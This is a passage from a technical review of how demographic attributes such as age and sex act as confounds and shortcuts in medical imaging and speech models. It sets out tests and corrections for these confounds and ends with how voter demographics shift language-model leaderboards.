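Information in an embedding has no effect on a prediction if the output layer does not use it. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, one that rises with signs of disease and one that rises with age. An output layer with weights of 1 and 0 uses only the first number, while one with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 uses both. A probe for age would score equally well in both cases, because its only input is the embedding.

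### Two readings of a successful probe

Many researchers treat a successful probe as a warning sign. For example, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* finds demographic bias in a chest X-ray model and uses a probe for sex, age and race to help explain it. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) examines whether models that encode an attribute more strongly also have larger gaps in underdiagnosis, the rate at which a model classifies ill people as healthy. A model cannot rely on an attribute that its embedding does not encode, so a successful probe shows at least that reliance is possible.

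The information may also be harmless. For example, the embeddings that revealed handedness in Bangla handwriting came from networks trained only on everyday photographs. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* acknowledges that a model may not use what it encodes, and *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) gives the same caveat about its own successful probes. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that it remained unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information.

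To decide between the two readings, researchers have to intervene, for example by altering the association between the attribute and the label, or by making the attribute easier or harder to read from the embedding. The results should change if the model relies on the attribute and stay about the same if it does not. Matched evaluation is one test of this kind, and the mirrored handwriting was another.

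### Shuffling labels within attribute groups

The restricted permutation test estimates how well a model could score by using the confound alone. Chaibub Neto, who built on earlier work by Rao and colleagues, describes these steps:

1. Divide the people into a training set and a test set, and divide each set into groups with the same attribute value, such as old and young.
2. Shuffle the labels within each group, so that an old person can receive only another old person's label.
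3. Train the model again on the shuffled labels and score it on the shuffled test labels.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the scores with the score on the real labels.

Shuffling the labels within each group leaves the number of ill people in each group unchanged, so the attribute predicts the label as well as before. Within a group, however, the label is no longer related to a person's data. The remaining score is what a model can achieve from the confound alone.

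In Chaibub Neto's illustration, seven of 16 people have the attribute. Four of those seven are ill, as are two of the other nine. Shuffling the labels within each group doesn't change these counts, so a rule that predicts illness only for people with the attribute always classifies 11 of the 16 correctly. Shuffling the labels among all 16 would break the association, and the rule would then classify about eight people correctly on average.

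The invented voice study, in which 80 of 100 cases and 20 of 100 controls were old, shows how to read the result. The table gives the accuracy of the best possible model for three kinds of recording:

| What the recordings reveal | Real labels | Labels shuffled within age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Age only | 80% | 80% |
| Age, and the disease with 90% accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| The disease with 90% accuracy, but not age | 90% | 64% |

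In the first row, the model scores no higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so there is no evidence that it has learned anything about the disease. In the second row, it scores higher with the real labels, so it has learned something about the disease. But the 80% is only the score that age could have supplied. When age and the signs of disease disagree, the best model in that row follows the signs of disease, so its answers do not depend on age.

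The third row shows a weakness of the test. The shuffled score is above 50% even though age has no direct effect on the recordings, because signs of disease also predict age in this dataset. Chaibub Neto proposes a formal test that treats a shuffled score above chance as evidence that the model has learned the confound, and it would give a false positive here. His simulations do not include this situation, because in them an attribute that is correlated with the label always affects the features too. Probing for age separately among cases and controls would distinguish this situation from one in which the model detects age directly.

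In one simulation with a strong confound and signs of disease in the features, the model's AUC was about 0.98 on the real labels and about 0.9 on shuffled labels. None of the 10,000 shuffles matched the real score. In another simulation, where the features contained no signs of disease, the model still reached an AUC of about 0.75, but more than half of the shuffles did at least as well (p = 0.59).

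Chaibub Neto also uses the shuffles to estimate what the AUC would have been without the association between attribute and label:

corrected AUC = 0.5 + (AUC − *m*) × *s*₀ / *s*,

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores after shuffling within groups, and *s*₀ is the standard deviation after shuffling among everyone. With 100 cases and 100 controls in the test set, *s*₀ is about 0.041. If the real AUC is 0.90, *m* is 0.80 and *s* is 0.03, the corrected AUC is about 0.64. The correction shares the weakness in the third row of the table, so it would take too much away from a model that detects only the disease.

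For a continuous attribute such as age, the result also depends on how researchers group the values. Suppose the oldest group covers everyone over 60, and its patients average 75 and its controls 65. Shuffling labels within that group removes the age difference between patients and controls. The shuffled score is then too low, and some of the model's age detection is mistaken for disease detection. Chaibub Neto recommends trying several groupings. Groups can also be too narrow, since shuffling changes nothing in a group that contains only patients. In the merged COVID-19 collections, where the patients were adults and the controls children, shuffling within age groups would reproduce the real labels exactly, so the test could not show whether the model relied on age.

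### Changing the mix of people in the training data

In a composition sweep, researchers train several models of the same kind, each on data with a different association between the label and an attribute such as age, and score them all on one fixed test set. If the models rely more on age as the training data become more skewed, their scores will fall on a test set matched on age. If the test set also changed, a difference in scores could come from the people in it instead of the models.

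In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) used a model to predict whether a patient was white from echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. They varied how strongly sex, the confound, was correlated with race in the data. At a bias of 50%, half of the white patients and half of the others were men. At 80%, men made up 80% of the white patients and 20% of the others. At 100%, all the white patients were men and all the others were women.

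When the sexes were matched across racial groups, the AUC for predicting race was 0.57. As the bias linking race to sex approached 100%, it rose towards 0.84, the AUC for predicting sex. Linking race to age in the same way raised the AUC for race to about 0.85. But when Duffy and colleagues varied the racial mix and tested predictions of sex and age instead, the AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 for sex and between 0.80 and 0.84 for age. Race was of little use as a shortcut because it is harder to predict from these videos than sex or age, which are both easy to predict.

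The test data must have become more skewed along with the training data. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each racial group, a model that recognised only sex would have an AUC of 0.5 for race, not 0.84. The experiment therefore shows how much a demographic skew can add to a benchmark score. Scoring the same models on a fixed, balanced test set would have shown how much of their ability to predict race remained without the skew.

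Matching on sex does not remove every confound either. Patients' other illnesses also differed by race. Chronic kidney disease, for example, was recorded for 41% of the Black patients' studies and 25% of the white patients'. Duffy and colleagues could predict whether patients were white from a list of these illnesses, without any video, with an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.59 for the video model trained at the same hospital without matching.

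In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, researchers trained networks to tell malignant from benign lesions, using training sets with seven mixes of men and women, from all men to all women. They repeated each mix with five random seeds, and for each seed they tested all the networks on the same balanced set. Overall scores stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Networks trained only or mostly on men did better on men, while those trained on balanced or mostly female data did about equally well on both sexes.

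However, every training set had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions within each sex. Sex therefore could not help predict the label, so the gap between men and women results from under-representation, not confounding. A sweep to test for confounding would have needed training sets in which malignant lesions were more common in one sex.

In the age experiment, performance declined with patient age whether the model was trained on a balanced set, mostly younger patients or mostly older patients. The three training sets differed in size, with 4,740 images in the younger one and 2,348 in the older one, which makes them harder to compare.

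The researchers suspected an age shortcut partly because of results from a version of the network that learned to predict age alongside malignancy. After training on mostly older patients, its age predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the true ages of people aged 50 or under. This shows that the network encoded age, as it was trained to do, but is not evidence that age influenced the cancer predictions.

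In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using brain scans. They had already found that separate networks could predict sex and race from the scans, with F1 scores of around 0.9 for sex. In the biased training sets, most of the people with Alzheimer's were of one sex and most of the healthy people were of the other. The test set reversed this pattern, so a network that used only sex would do worse than chance.

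The networks performed considerably worse than those trained and tested on the same mix, especially at recognising Alzheimer's disease. Achara and colleagues changed both the training and test sets, so differences between the people tested could account for some of the drop. But accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones. Unlike a harder test set, reliance on sex would explain that pattern. The drop was smaller for race, where the imbalance was also milder because the main dataset included only 85 Black people.

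Achara and colleagues also used heat maps to rank brain regions by their importance to three networks: one trained on biased data, one on the baseline data, and one to predict the attribute. They then subtracted the baseline ranking from each of the other two and correlated the two sets of differences. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 for sex and were 0.32 and 0.08 for race.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because subtracting the same ranking from two others makes the differences correlate. Three unrelated, equally variable rankings would give a correlation of about 0.5. When Achara and colleagues used a permutation test to allow for this, only three of the six comparisons were significant, including the one at 0.08. The reversed test sets are better evidence of a shortcut than the heat maps.

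### Changing how strongly the model encodes the attribute

Researchers can also change the network instead of the data. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays and gave each one a second output layer that predicted age. During training, this layer's errors also adjusted the rest of the network. Scaling these adjustments up made the network encode age more strongly, and reversing their sign made it encode age more weakly. Reversing the sign is also used as a remedy for bias.

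Researchers trained five networks in each of 25 settings, then froze each network and trained a linear probe on it to predict age. With an ordinary effusion network, the probe's average error was 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age gave 6.4.

For each network, they also measured how quickly its error rates changed with patients' age. If the network relies on age, encoding age more strongly should make its error rates more unequal. The probe's error falls as the encoding gets stronger, so reliance should appear as a negative correlation between the probe's error and the inequality. The table includes a separate skin model that recognises acne:

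| Task and training data | Age gap between people with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, skewed on purpose | 11.2 years | −0.67 | about 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Effusion, balanced | about zero | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

Strong encoding of age made the effusion networks' errors more unequal when age was correlated with the label, but not when the researchers had removed that correlation. The difference was clearest among networks that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Their performance changed by about 1.6% per decade of age when the training data was balanced and by about 47% per decade when it was skewed. A probe alone would have given nearly the same result for both groups.

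Brown and colleagues found no shortcut in the acne model, although it encoded age, missed acne more often in older people, and had the largest age gap in its data. They suggest that the difference in missed cases could have other causes, such as acne looking different at different ages. The acne result is better described as inconclusive, because the correlation of −0.18 is almost as strong as the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, and the two fall on either side of the 5% significance threshold.

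The method also detected reliance on race in networks that recognised an enlarged heart. Networks that encoded race more strongly had error rates that differed more between Black and white patients (the correlation was 0.47, where a higher probe score here meant stronger encoding). Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

Shortcut testing works only if the settings produce a wide range of encoding strengths, and it does not measure the size of the shortcut's effect. Brown and colleagues also use "shortcut" only for an effect that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance, not for every confound that a model uses. Someone who wants to know whether a benchmark score is inflated could instead compare each network's encoding of age with its score on age-matched people, using the same set of networks.

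A quicker alternative is to erase the attribute from the embeddings of an existing network. Askari and Golnari (2026) did this for chest X-rays in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, using LEACE, which removes the information a linear classifier could use to predict an attribute. They erased age, sex and race together from the embeddings of two networks and trained new classifiers on what was left.

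| | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis gap for people under 40, before erasure | 16.7 points | 13.6 points |
| The same gap after erasure | 5.4 points | 10.1 points |
| AUC of a nonlinear probe for age, before erasure | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| The same AUC after erasure | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The gap is the difference in percentage points from the largest age group. It shrank in both networks, so the original classifiers had apparently relied on some of the erased information. It shrank less in RAD-DINO, where a nonlinear probe could still predict age fairly well. The classifiers were also nonlinear, so they may have kept using the remaining age information. The smaller reduction fits the idea that the classifiers relied on age, but only two networks were compared. The whole change also cannot be attributed to age because three attributes were erased at once. In addition, erasure can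 remove signs of disease that vary with age. The diagnostic AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

Sex is an example of information that may be harmless. A linear probe predicted it more easily than any other attribute, with an AUC of 0.998 on RAD-DINO, yet the underdiagnosis gap between men and women was close to zero before and after erasure. Anyone who ranked the attributes by probe score would have investigated sex first and age second.

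### Comparing the weights of two classifiers

The output layer and a linear probe both assign a weight to every number in the embedding, so their weights can be compared directly. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) trains a probe for the attribute on the frozen embeddings, discards directions in which the embeddings hardly vary, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. In the opening example, the probe for age has weights of 0 and 1. Its cosine with the output layer that ignores age (weights of 1 and 0) is 0, and its cosine with the one that uses age (0.8 and 0.6) is 0.6.

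The researchers tested the method on fetal ultrasound images, with the scanner model as the possible shortcut. They trained a network to recognise the body part in each image. A probe could identify the scanner from the network's embeddings with an AUC of 0.914, but the cosines between the two tasks were close to zero. The researchers then selected images so that about 70% of those showing each body part came from one scanner. The cosines rose, most clearly in networks trained to predict both the body part and the scanner, but stayed near zero when the selection was balanced. Accuracy was similar in all versions, so it would not have revealed the change.

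A high cosine between the weights of two classifiers means that they use similar features, but it does not show which task depends on the other. It also means little if the probe performs badly. In a model that predicts premature birth, the probe for birth weight aligned strongly with the premature birth classifier, but the probe's AUC was only 0.612, so the paper rightly disregards that result. The fetal images could not be used to test for reliance on demographics either, because the probes for the mother's age and ethnicity performed close to chance.

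A low cosine can also be misleading. Suppose an embedding has two numbers that both rise with age, but the first is noisy and the second is not. A probe for age will put almost all its weight on the second number. An output layer that uses only the first will have a cosine of about 0 with the probe, even though its predictions rise with age. Comparing the model's predictions for old and young people with the same diagnosis would reveal this dependence on age.

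### Which of two features a network learns

If age and a sign of disease predict the label equally well in the training data, a network could learn to use either. Researchers can find out which it learned by testing it on people for whom the two predict different labels, such as ill young people and healthy old people.

Which feature a classifier relies on depends partly on which one changes the embedding more. Suppose that the disease adds 1 to the first number in an embedding, old age adds 2 to the second, and everyone in the training data is either ill and old or healthy and young. The average embedding is (1, 2) for the ill and (0, 0) for the healthy. A simple classifier assigns each new person to the nearer average. An ill young person, at (1, 0), is 2 units from the ill average and 1 unit from the healthy one, so the classifier labels that person healthy. It has relied on age, although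 both features predicted the training labels perfectly.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates two properties that determine how strongly a feature competes with others: predictivity, which is how often the feature agrees with the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is much harder to define, and researchers have measured it in several ways. That paper uses features that require a network to work out whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even, and treats features based on longer strings as less available. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses a mathematical description of training to estimate how quickly a network will learn each feature.

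A network may even rely more on the less predictive of two features. In an experiment in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a linear classifier could read the easy feature directly from the input, while the difficult feature required combining inputs, for example by checking whether exactly one of two was switched on. The difficult feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature only weakly predicted the label, the network relied on the difficult one, but when the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, the network relied more on the easy one.

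The preferred feature was also the one that a probe could read more easily from the untrained network. Probing can therefore help predict a shortcut, even though it cannot confirm one after training. Researchers could probe an untrained or general-purpose network for both the attribute and the label, and be most suspicious of attributes that are easier to read than the label.

The 80% and 90% come from a small network and artificial data, so the point at which a network switches will differ for real recordings and images. But demographic attributes can be much more available than the signs of disease. A linear probe on RAD-DINO's embeddings of chest X-rays recognised sex with an AUC of 0.998, while linear classifiers for the diagnoses on the same embeddings averaged 0.772. If a benchmark built from such images had mostly male patients and mostly female controls, a network would probably learn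 to recognise sex even if the signs of disease predicted the label somewhat better.

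## Correcting the data, the model or the reported score

The most reliable way to stop a network from using sex or age as a shortcut is to collect data in which neither predicts the label. Researchers with an existing dataset have to correct the sample, the features or the network instead.

### Recruiting matched controls

In matched recruitment, researchers look for a control of the same sex and a similar age for each patient. This takes longer than accepting any healthy volunteer, and matching on more attributes leaves fewer eligible controls, so matched datasets tend to be small. PC-GITA, a Parkinson's speech dataset that Akhaddar and colleagues used alongside mPower, has equal numbers of patients and controls and of men and women, but only 100 people.

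Matching also protects only against attributes the recruiters thought of. *From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025) describes speech recordings from the Quebec Parkinson Network. Age is well balanced, averaging 65.9 years for patients and 63.7 for controls, but men make up 64% of the patients and 31% of the controls. French is the first language of 73% of the patients and 44% of the controls, so a model that detected only whether someone's first language was French would have an AUC of about 0.65.

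Matching people after recruitment means discarding some of them. In the Swedish COPD recordings, Kafentzis and Arvaniti paired patients with controls within two years of their age. On average they could form 24 pairs from 67 people, and most of the rest were younger controls. With 24 pairs, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.076, so even a model that scores 0.65 is hard to distinguish from chance.

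### Subsampling and reweighting

The Quebec data contain 133 men and 75 women with Parkinson's disease, and 16 men and 36 women without it. Subsampling to equal numbers of men and women within each group would keep 150 of the 208 patients but only 32 of the 52 controls.

Reweighting keeps everyone and changes how much each person counts in training. A person with attribute *a* and label *y* receives the weight

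*w*(*a*, *y*) = P(*a*) P(*y*) / P(*a*, *y*).

Reweighting gives each person a weight equal to the share of people who would have their combination of attribute and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) credits the method to Kamiran and Calders, who also proposed resampling people according to these weights. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that reweighting leaves the labels unchanged and suits any model that accepts such weights.

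For male controls in the Quebec data, the weight is (149/260 × 52/260) / (16/260) = 1.86. The full set is:

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male patients | 133 | 0.90 | 119.2 |
| Female patients | 75 | 1.18 | 88.8 |
| Male controls | 16 | 1.86 | 29.8 |
| Female controls | 36 | 0.62 | 22.2 |

After weighting, men make up 57% of both groups, and the AUC for sex alone falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

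Unequal weights make estimates less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here the 52 controls have an effective sample size of about 39. If only one of the 52 had been a man, his weight would have been 26.8, about 54 times that of each woman, and the effective sample size would have been about four. The model might then learn the peculiarities of that man's voice or microphone as signs of health.

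If there were no male controls, P(*a*, *y*) would be zero and the formula would be undefined. Weighting cannot make up for people missing from the data, such as Canadian controls in the Bridge2AI recordings.

Weights calculated for sex also don't remove the association between language and diagnosis. Correcting for both at once requires a separate weight for each combination of sex, language and diagnosis, which makes the smallest groups even smaller. *From Black Box to Biomarker* uses sampling, weighting and data augmentation in training, and a test set balanced on age, sex, language and diagnosis.

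### Regressing the attribute out of the features

Deleting the age column does not remove the information about age in the other features. Kafentzis and Arvaniti measured how strongly 49 acoustic measures, such as pitch and irregular vocal cord vibration, correlate with age. The strongest correlation was 0.45 and the median was 0.19, so no single measure is a good substitute for age, but a model can combine several to estimate it.

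Leaving age out of training may still help. Kafentzis and Arvaniti trained otherwise identical models with and without age and tested them on the age-matched pairs. With acoustic measures and gender as inputs, the AUC was 0.682 without age and 0.626 with it. When the models also received answers about throat symptoms, the AUC was 0.679 without age and 0.580 with it. The confidence intervals are wide, but two other types of model also scored higher without age on average.

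Kafentzis and Arvaniti conclude that models given age learn less from the voice, but part of the difference could come from how AUC is calculated. AUC compares every patient with every control, not just the two members of a pair, so a model that assigns higher risk to older people may rank a healthy 80-year-old above an ill 60-year-old. Comparing scores only within pairs would separate the two explanations.

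A more thorough approach is to regress age out of each feature. Researchers fit a line that predicts the feature from age, then replace each person's value with the difference between the actual and predicted values. They should fit the line on the training set in each fold and apply it unchanged to the test set. If they fit it on everyone, data from people in the test set affects the features the model uses to predict those people's labels. This leakage matters most when a dataset is small and the regression includes many attributes.

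Adjusting a feature for age with a linear fit removes only the linear part of their relationship. If the feature peaks in middle age, some information about age will remain, and a flexible model can use it.

Regression can also remove signs of disease. Suppose a voice measure is 1 in everyone who is ill and 0 in everyone who is healthy, whatever their age. In the invented study from the start, 80 of the 100 old people and 20 of the 100 young people are ill, so the measure averages 0.8 among the old and 0.2 among the young. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.2 for an ill old person and −0.2 for a healthy young one. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.4, which ordinary measurement noise could hide. Fitting the regression only on healthy people would avoid this, because their average is 0 at both ages.

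Krämer, Stumme and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of cognitive performance differences in older age from multimodal neuroimaging data*, show how much an adjustment can change a result. They used brain scans to predict the cognitive test scores of 594 healthy adults aged 55 to 85. They regressed age, sex and education out of the test scores instead of the scan features, and did so within the cross-validation. The table gives the share of variation explained (R²) across their models, where a negative value is worse than guessing the average:

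| Inputs | R² |
|---|---|
| Brain scans, without demographic adjustment | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Brain scans, with demographic adjustment | −0.04 to 0.01 |
| Age, sex and education only | 0.32 to 0.34 |
| Brain scans, age, sex and education | 0.12 to 0.33 |

The scans added no predictive information beyond three facts that a short questionnaire could supply. The models may still have done more than estimate people's ages. If ageing impairs memory through brain changes visible in the scans, removing the effect of age also removes the effect of those changes.

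### Removing the attribute from a network

Adversarial training tries to make the attribute unreadable from a network's embedding. It uses the sign reversal from Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing. The extra output layer still learns to predict age, but the shared part of the network learns to minimise

label error − λ × age error,

so it gains by making age harder to predict. A larger λ hides age more thoroughly but puts more information about the disease at risk.

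The age layer may fail to predict age even though the embedding still contains information about it, so researchers should train a new probe on the finished network. A more basic problem arises when age and disease are correlated in the training data. In the invented study, predictions that reveal nothing about age must label the same share of old and young people as ill. If a model that could recognise the disease perfectly had to label half of each age group as ill, it would miss 30 ill old people and flag 30 healthy young ones, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 70%. Reweighting the training data first would remove this conflict by making the disease equally common in both age groups.

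Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, edit the network after training instead. One of their datasets consists of transcripts of 290 people describing a picture. Of these people, 126 women and 66 men had dementia, and 57 women and 41 men did not. Gender alone predicts dementia with an AUC of only 0.54, so they resampled the data to create stronger confounds. In one version, five-sixths of the men and one-sixth of the women in the training set had dementia, and the test set reversed these proportions.

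Researchers trained one copy of BERT, a language model, to recognise dementia and another to recognise gender from transcripts of healthy people. They then found the weights that had changed most in both copies and set them to zero in the dementia model. Zeroing 10% of these weights reduced the difference in false-positive rates between men and women from 0.22 to 0.03. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model ranks people with dementia above the others, fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

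These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The training set of 480 would have needed about 200 men with dementia, but the data contain only 66, so each man would appear at least three times on average. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the duplicates weaken their findings. They also tried many masking levels, and the 10% is a favourable example from the resulting curves. A test on new people with the masking level fixed in advance would be more convincing.

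Sheng and colleagues also found that performance differed between men and women when the data were perfectly balanced. They call this confounding, but gender cannot predict the label in balanced data, so the difference is a subgroup gap. Masking weights to hide gender would not necessarily close that gap.

### When the attribute is a real risk factor

Parkinson's disease becomes more common with age, and Akhaddar and colleagues cite an estimate that it is 1.5 times as common in men as in women. Researchers disagree about whether a model should ignore age and sex when they are related to disease in this way. Sheng and colleagues accept that dementia rates differ between the sexes but argue that predictions from speech should not depend on gender. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* argues that forcing a model to ignore age is often undesirable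 because age is clinically informative. Kafentzis and Arvaniti would exclude an attribute if it is a confounder created by the recruitment design and not a cause of the disease. That rule is hard to apply to age, which can both raise the risk of a disease and differ between patients and controls because of recruitment.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured what can go wrong when a correction removes a real difference. They simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of several conditions. In one condition, the labels were correct, and a minority group that made up 20% of the people had a true disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else.

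Reweighting pulls each group's predicted risk towards the overall rate, here 10.7%. This rate is close to the majority's, so the minority's predictions change most. The share of ill minority members whom the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from the rise in the minority's rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so it would not have revealed the harm.

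The models in this simulation received group membership as an input, and the effect may differ when they have to infer it. Ionescu and colleagues also point out that the same shift can help when a group's recorded rate is too low because doctors missed some of its cases.

The 2026 decorrelation method is a compromise between ignoring age and using it freely. The researchers trained networks to detect an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. After one pass through the training data, they measured each image's difficulty as |*p* − *y*|, the distance between the predicted probability and the true label (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). Difficulty fell with age among ill people and rose with age among healthy people. For example, a network might give an ill 40-year-old a probability of 0.5 and an ill 80-year-old 0.8, so their difficulties would be 0.5 and 0.2.

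For the rest of training, the method fits a line of difficulty against age in each batch of images, separately for ill and healthy people, and adds the squared slope to the loss. Images far from the general trend count less, as do batches with little variety in age. The penalty flattens the straight-line trend but does not correct more complicated relationships between difficulty and age.

The researchers also made the training set younger and the test set older to see which methods still worked. The table shows how much the true- and false-positive rates changed per decade of age, so lower figures are better:

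| | Enlarged heart, no shift | Enlarged heart, largest shift | Fluid, no shift | Fluid, largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2% | 32.3% | 17.6% | 18.2% |
| Batches with evenly spread ages | 30.9% | 38.0% | 12.3% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial training | 21.7% | 32.2% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Slope penalty | 17.7% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 8.8% |

Under the largest shift, adversarial training lost almost all of its benefit, while the slope penalty kept much of its benefit and lowered the AUC by less than 0.004 on average. The comparison somewhat favours this new method, because the penalty acts on nearly the same age trend that the table reports.

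The results do not show that the method removes only spurious uses of age. A model that used age only as a genuine risk factor would also give older people higher probabilities of illness, which makes ill older people easier to classify and healthy older people harder. The penalty would flatten that trend too.

Whether a signal is spurious depends on what researchers claim the model does. If they claim it predicts who is ill, it can legitimately use age, and they should test it on people like those a clinic would see and compare it with a model that uses only age. If they claim it detects the disease in the voice, it should not rely on age, so they should test it on patients and controls of the same age.

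A model that is allowed to use sex or age still needs data in which their association with the disease is realistic. If Parkinson's is 1.5 times as common in men, and there are equal numbers of men and women at the relevant ages, about 60% of patients should be men. The Quebec patients are close to this, at 64%, but only 31% of the controls are men when about half should be, which raises the odds ratio for men to 4.0. Weighting each male control by 1.63 and each female control by 0.72 would lower it to 1.8. This would correct most of the recruitment error while keeping the real difference between men and women.

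### What a benchmark report should contain

Readers can check for a demographic shortcut if a benchmark report gives three things:

1. **A table of each attribute against the label.** It should count people, not recordings, and show the full spread of ages. It should also name attributes that nobody recorded, which readers might otherwise assume were balanced.
2. **The score of a demographics-only baseline on the same splits.** The baseline should be able to fit more than a steady rise with age. In the Swedish data, ranking people by how close they are to 78, instead of simply by age, raises the AUC from 0.677 to 0.721, because the very oldest participants were all controls.
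3. **The model's score on matched cases and controls.** The report should state how many people remain, the confidence interval, and the AUC of each attribute in the matched sample. In the Swedish pairs, age had an AUC of 0.510 and gender 0.479, compared with 0.717 for a model that used only acoustic measures (95% interval 0.552 to 0.859).

Kafentzis and Arvaniti recommend reporting the AUC of the attribute alone because groups can have the same average age but different age distributions. The distributions can differ even when this AUC is 0.5, for example if all the patients are 70 and half of the controls are 50 and half are 90, but the table of ages would show the difference.

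If one group has no comparable controls, researchers cannot calculate a matched score for it. They should say so and limit their claim, as Shukla and colleagues did for dementia.

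## When the people in the data are the raters: language-model rankings

In the health datasets, each person either had the disease or did not, and skewed recruitment only made the answer easier to guess. Language-model rankings usually have no such independent answer. People vote for whichever of two responses they prefer, and their votes are the labels. If young and old people prefer different responses, the mix of voters determines which response counts as better. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French government-backed ranking site Compar:IA, notes that such rankings measure preference and do not directly measure accuracy.

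A model can benefit from a skew like this without recognising anyone's age, as long as the people who vote prefer its answers.

### From votes to a ranking

Many leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons published in 1952. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the steps for one of them, Showdown:

1. Show a user responses from two unnamed models and record which one the user prefers, or a tie.
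2. Give each model a strength β, and assume that model 1 beats model 2 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁ − β₂))).
3. Find the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side.
4. Fix one model's score at 1,000, because only differences between strengths matter, and convert the rest to the Elo scale used in chess.
5. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the votes to get confidence intervals. A model's rank is one plus the number of rivals that are clearly ahead of it.

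On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by *D* points wins a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of the votes between them. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led Claude Opus 4.1 by 19 points on Showdown, which corresponds to about 53% of the votes. The next five models were within about 15 points of one another, so the first of the five would beat the last only about 52% of the time. A small change in who votes could reorder models separated by such narrow margins.

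Suppose that 70% of young voters prefer model A to model B, but only 40% of old voters do. If a share *y* of the votes comes from young people, A wins 0.4 + 0.3*y* of them:

| Young voters | Votes for A | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 100 |
| 50% | 55% | 35 |
| 20% | 46% | −28 |

A wins if more than a third of the voters are young. As with the medical datasets, collecting more votes in the same way would not correct a skew.

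Differences between voters also undermine the assumption that each model has a single strength. Suppose that young voters prefer A to B 90% of the time but are evenly divided between B and C, while old voters are evenly divided between A and B but prefer B to C 90% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds within each group, both groups prefer A to C 90% of the time. In an equal mix of the two groups, A beats B and B beats C, each 70% of the time. The formula predicts from those two results that A will beat C 84% of the time, but the true figure is 90%. No set of scores fits all three results, so the fitted scores depend on how often voters compare each pair. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) cites a proof by Haghtalab and colleagues that Bradley–Terry rankings lose a stability property because voters differ.

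### Rankings with recorded voters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links ratings of language models to detailed profiles of the raters. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the whole sample still contains too many white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

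*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a larger project that ranks 28 models that were current in 2025. The project recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie.

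A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places. The average difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and among older people in both countries.

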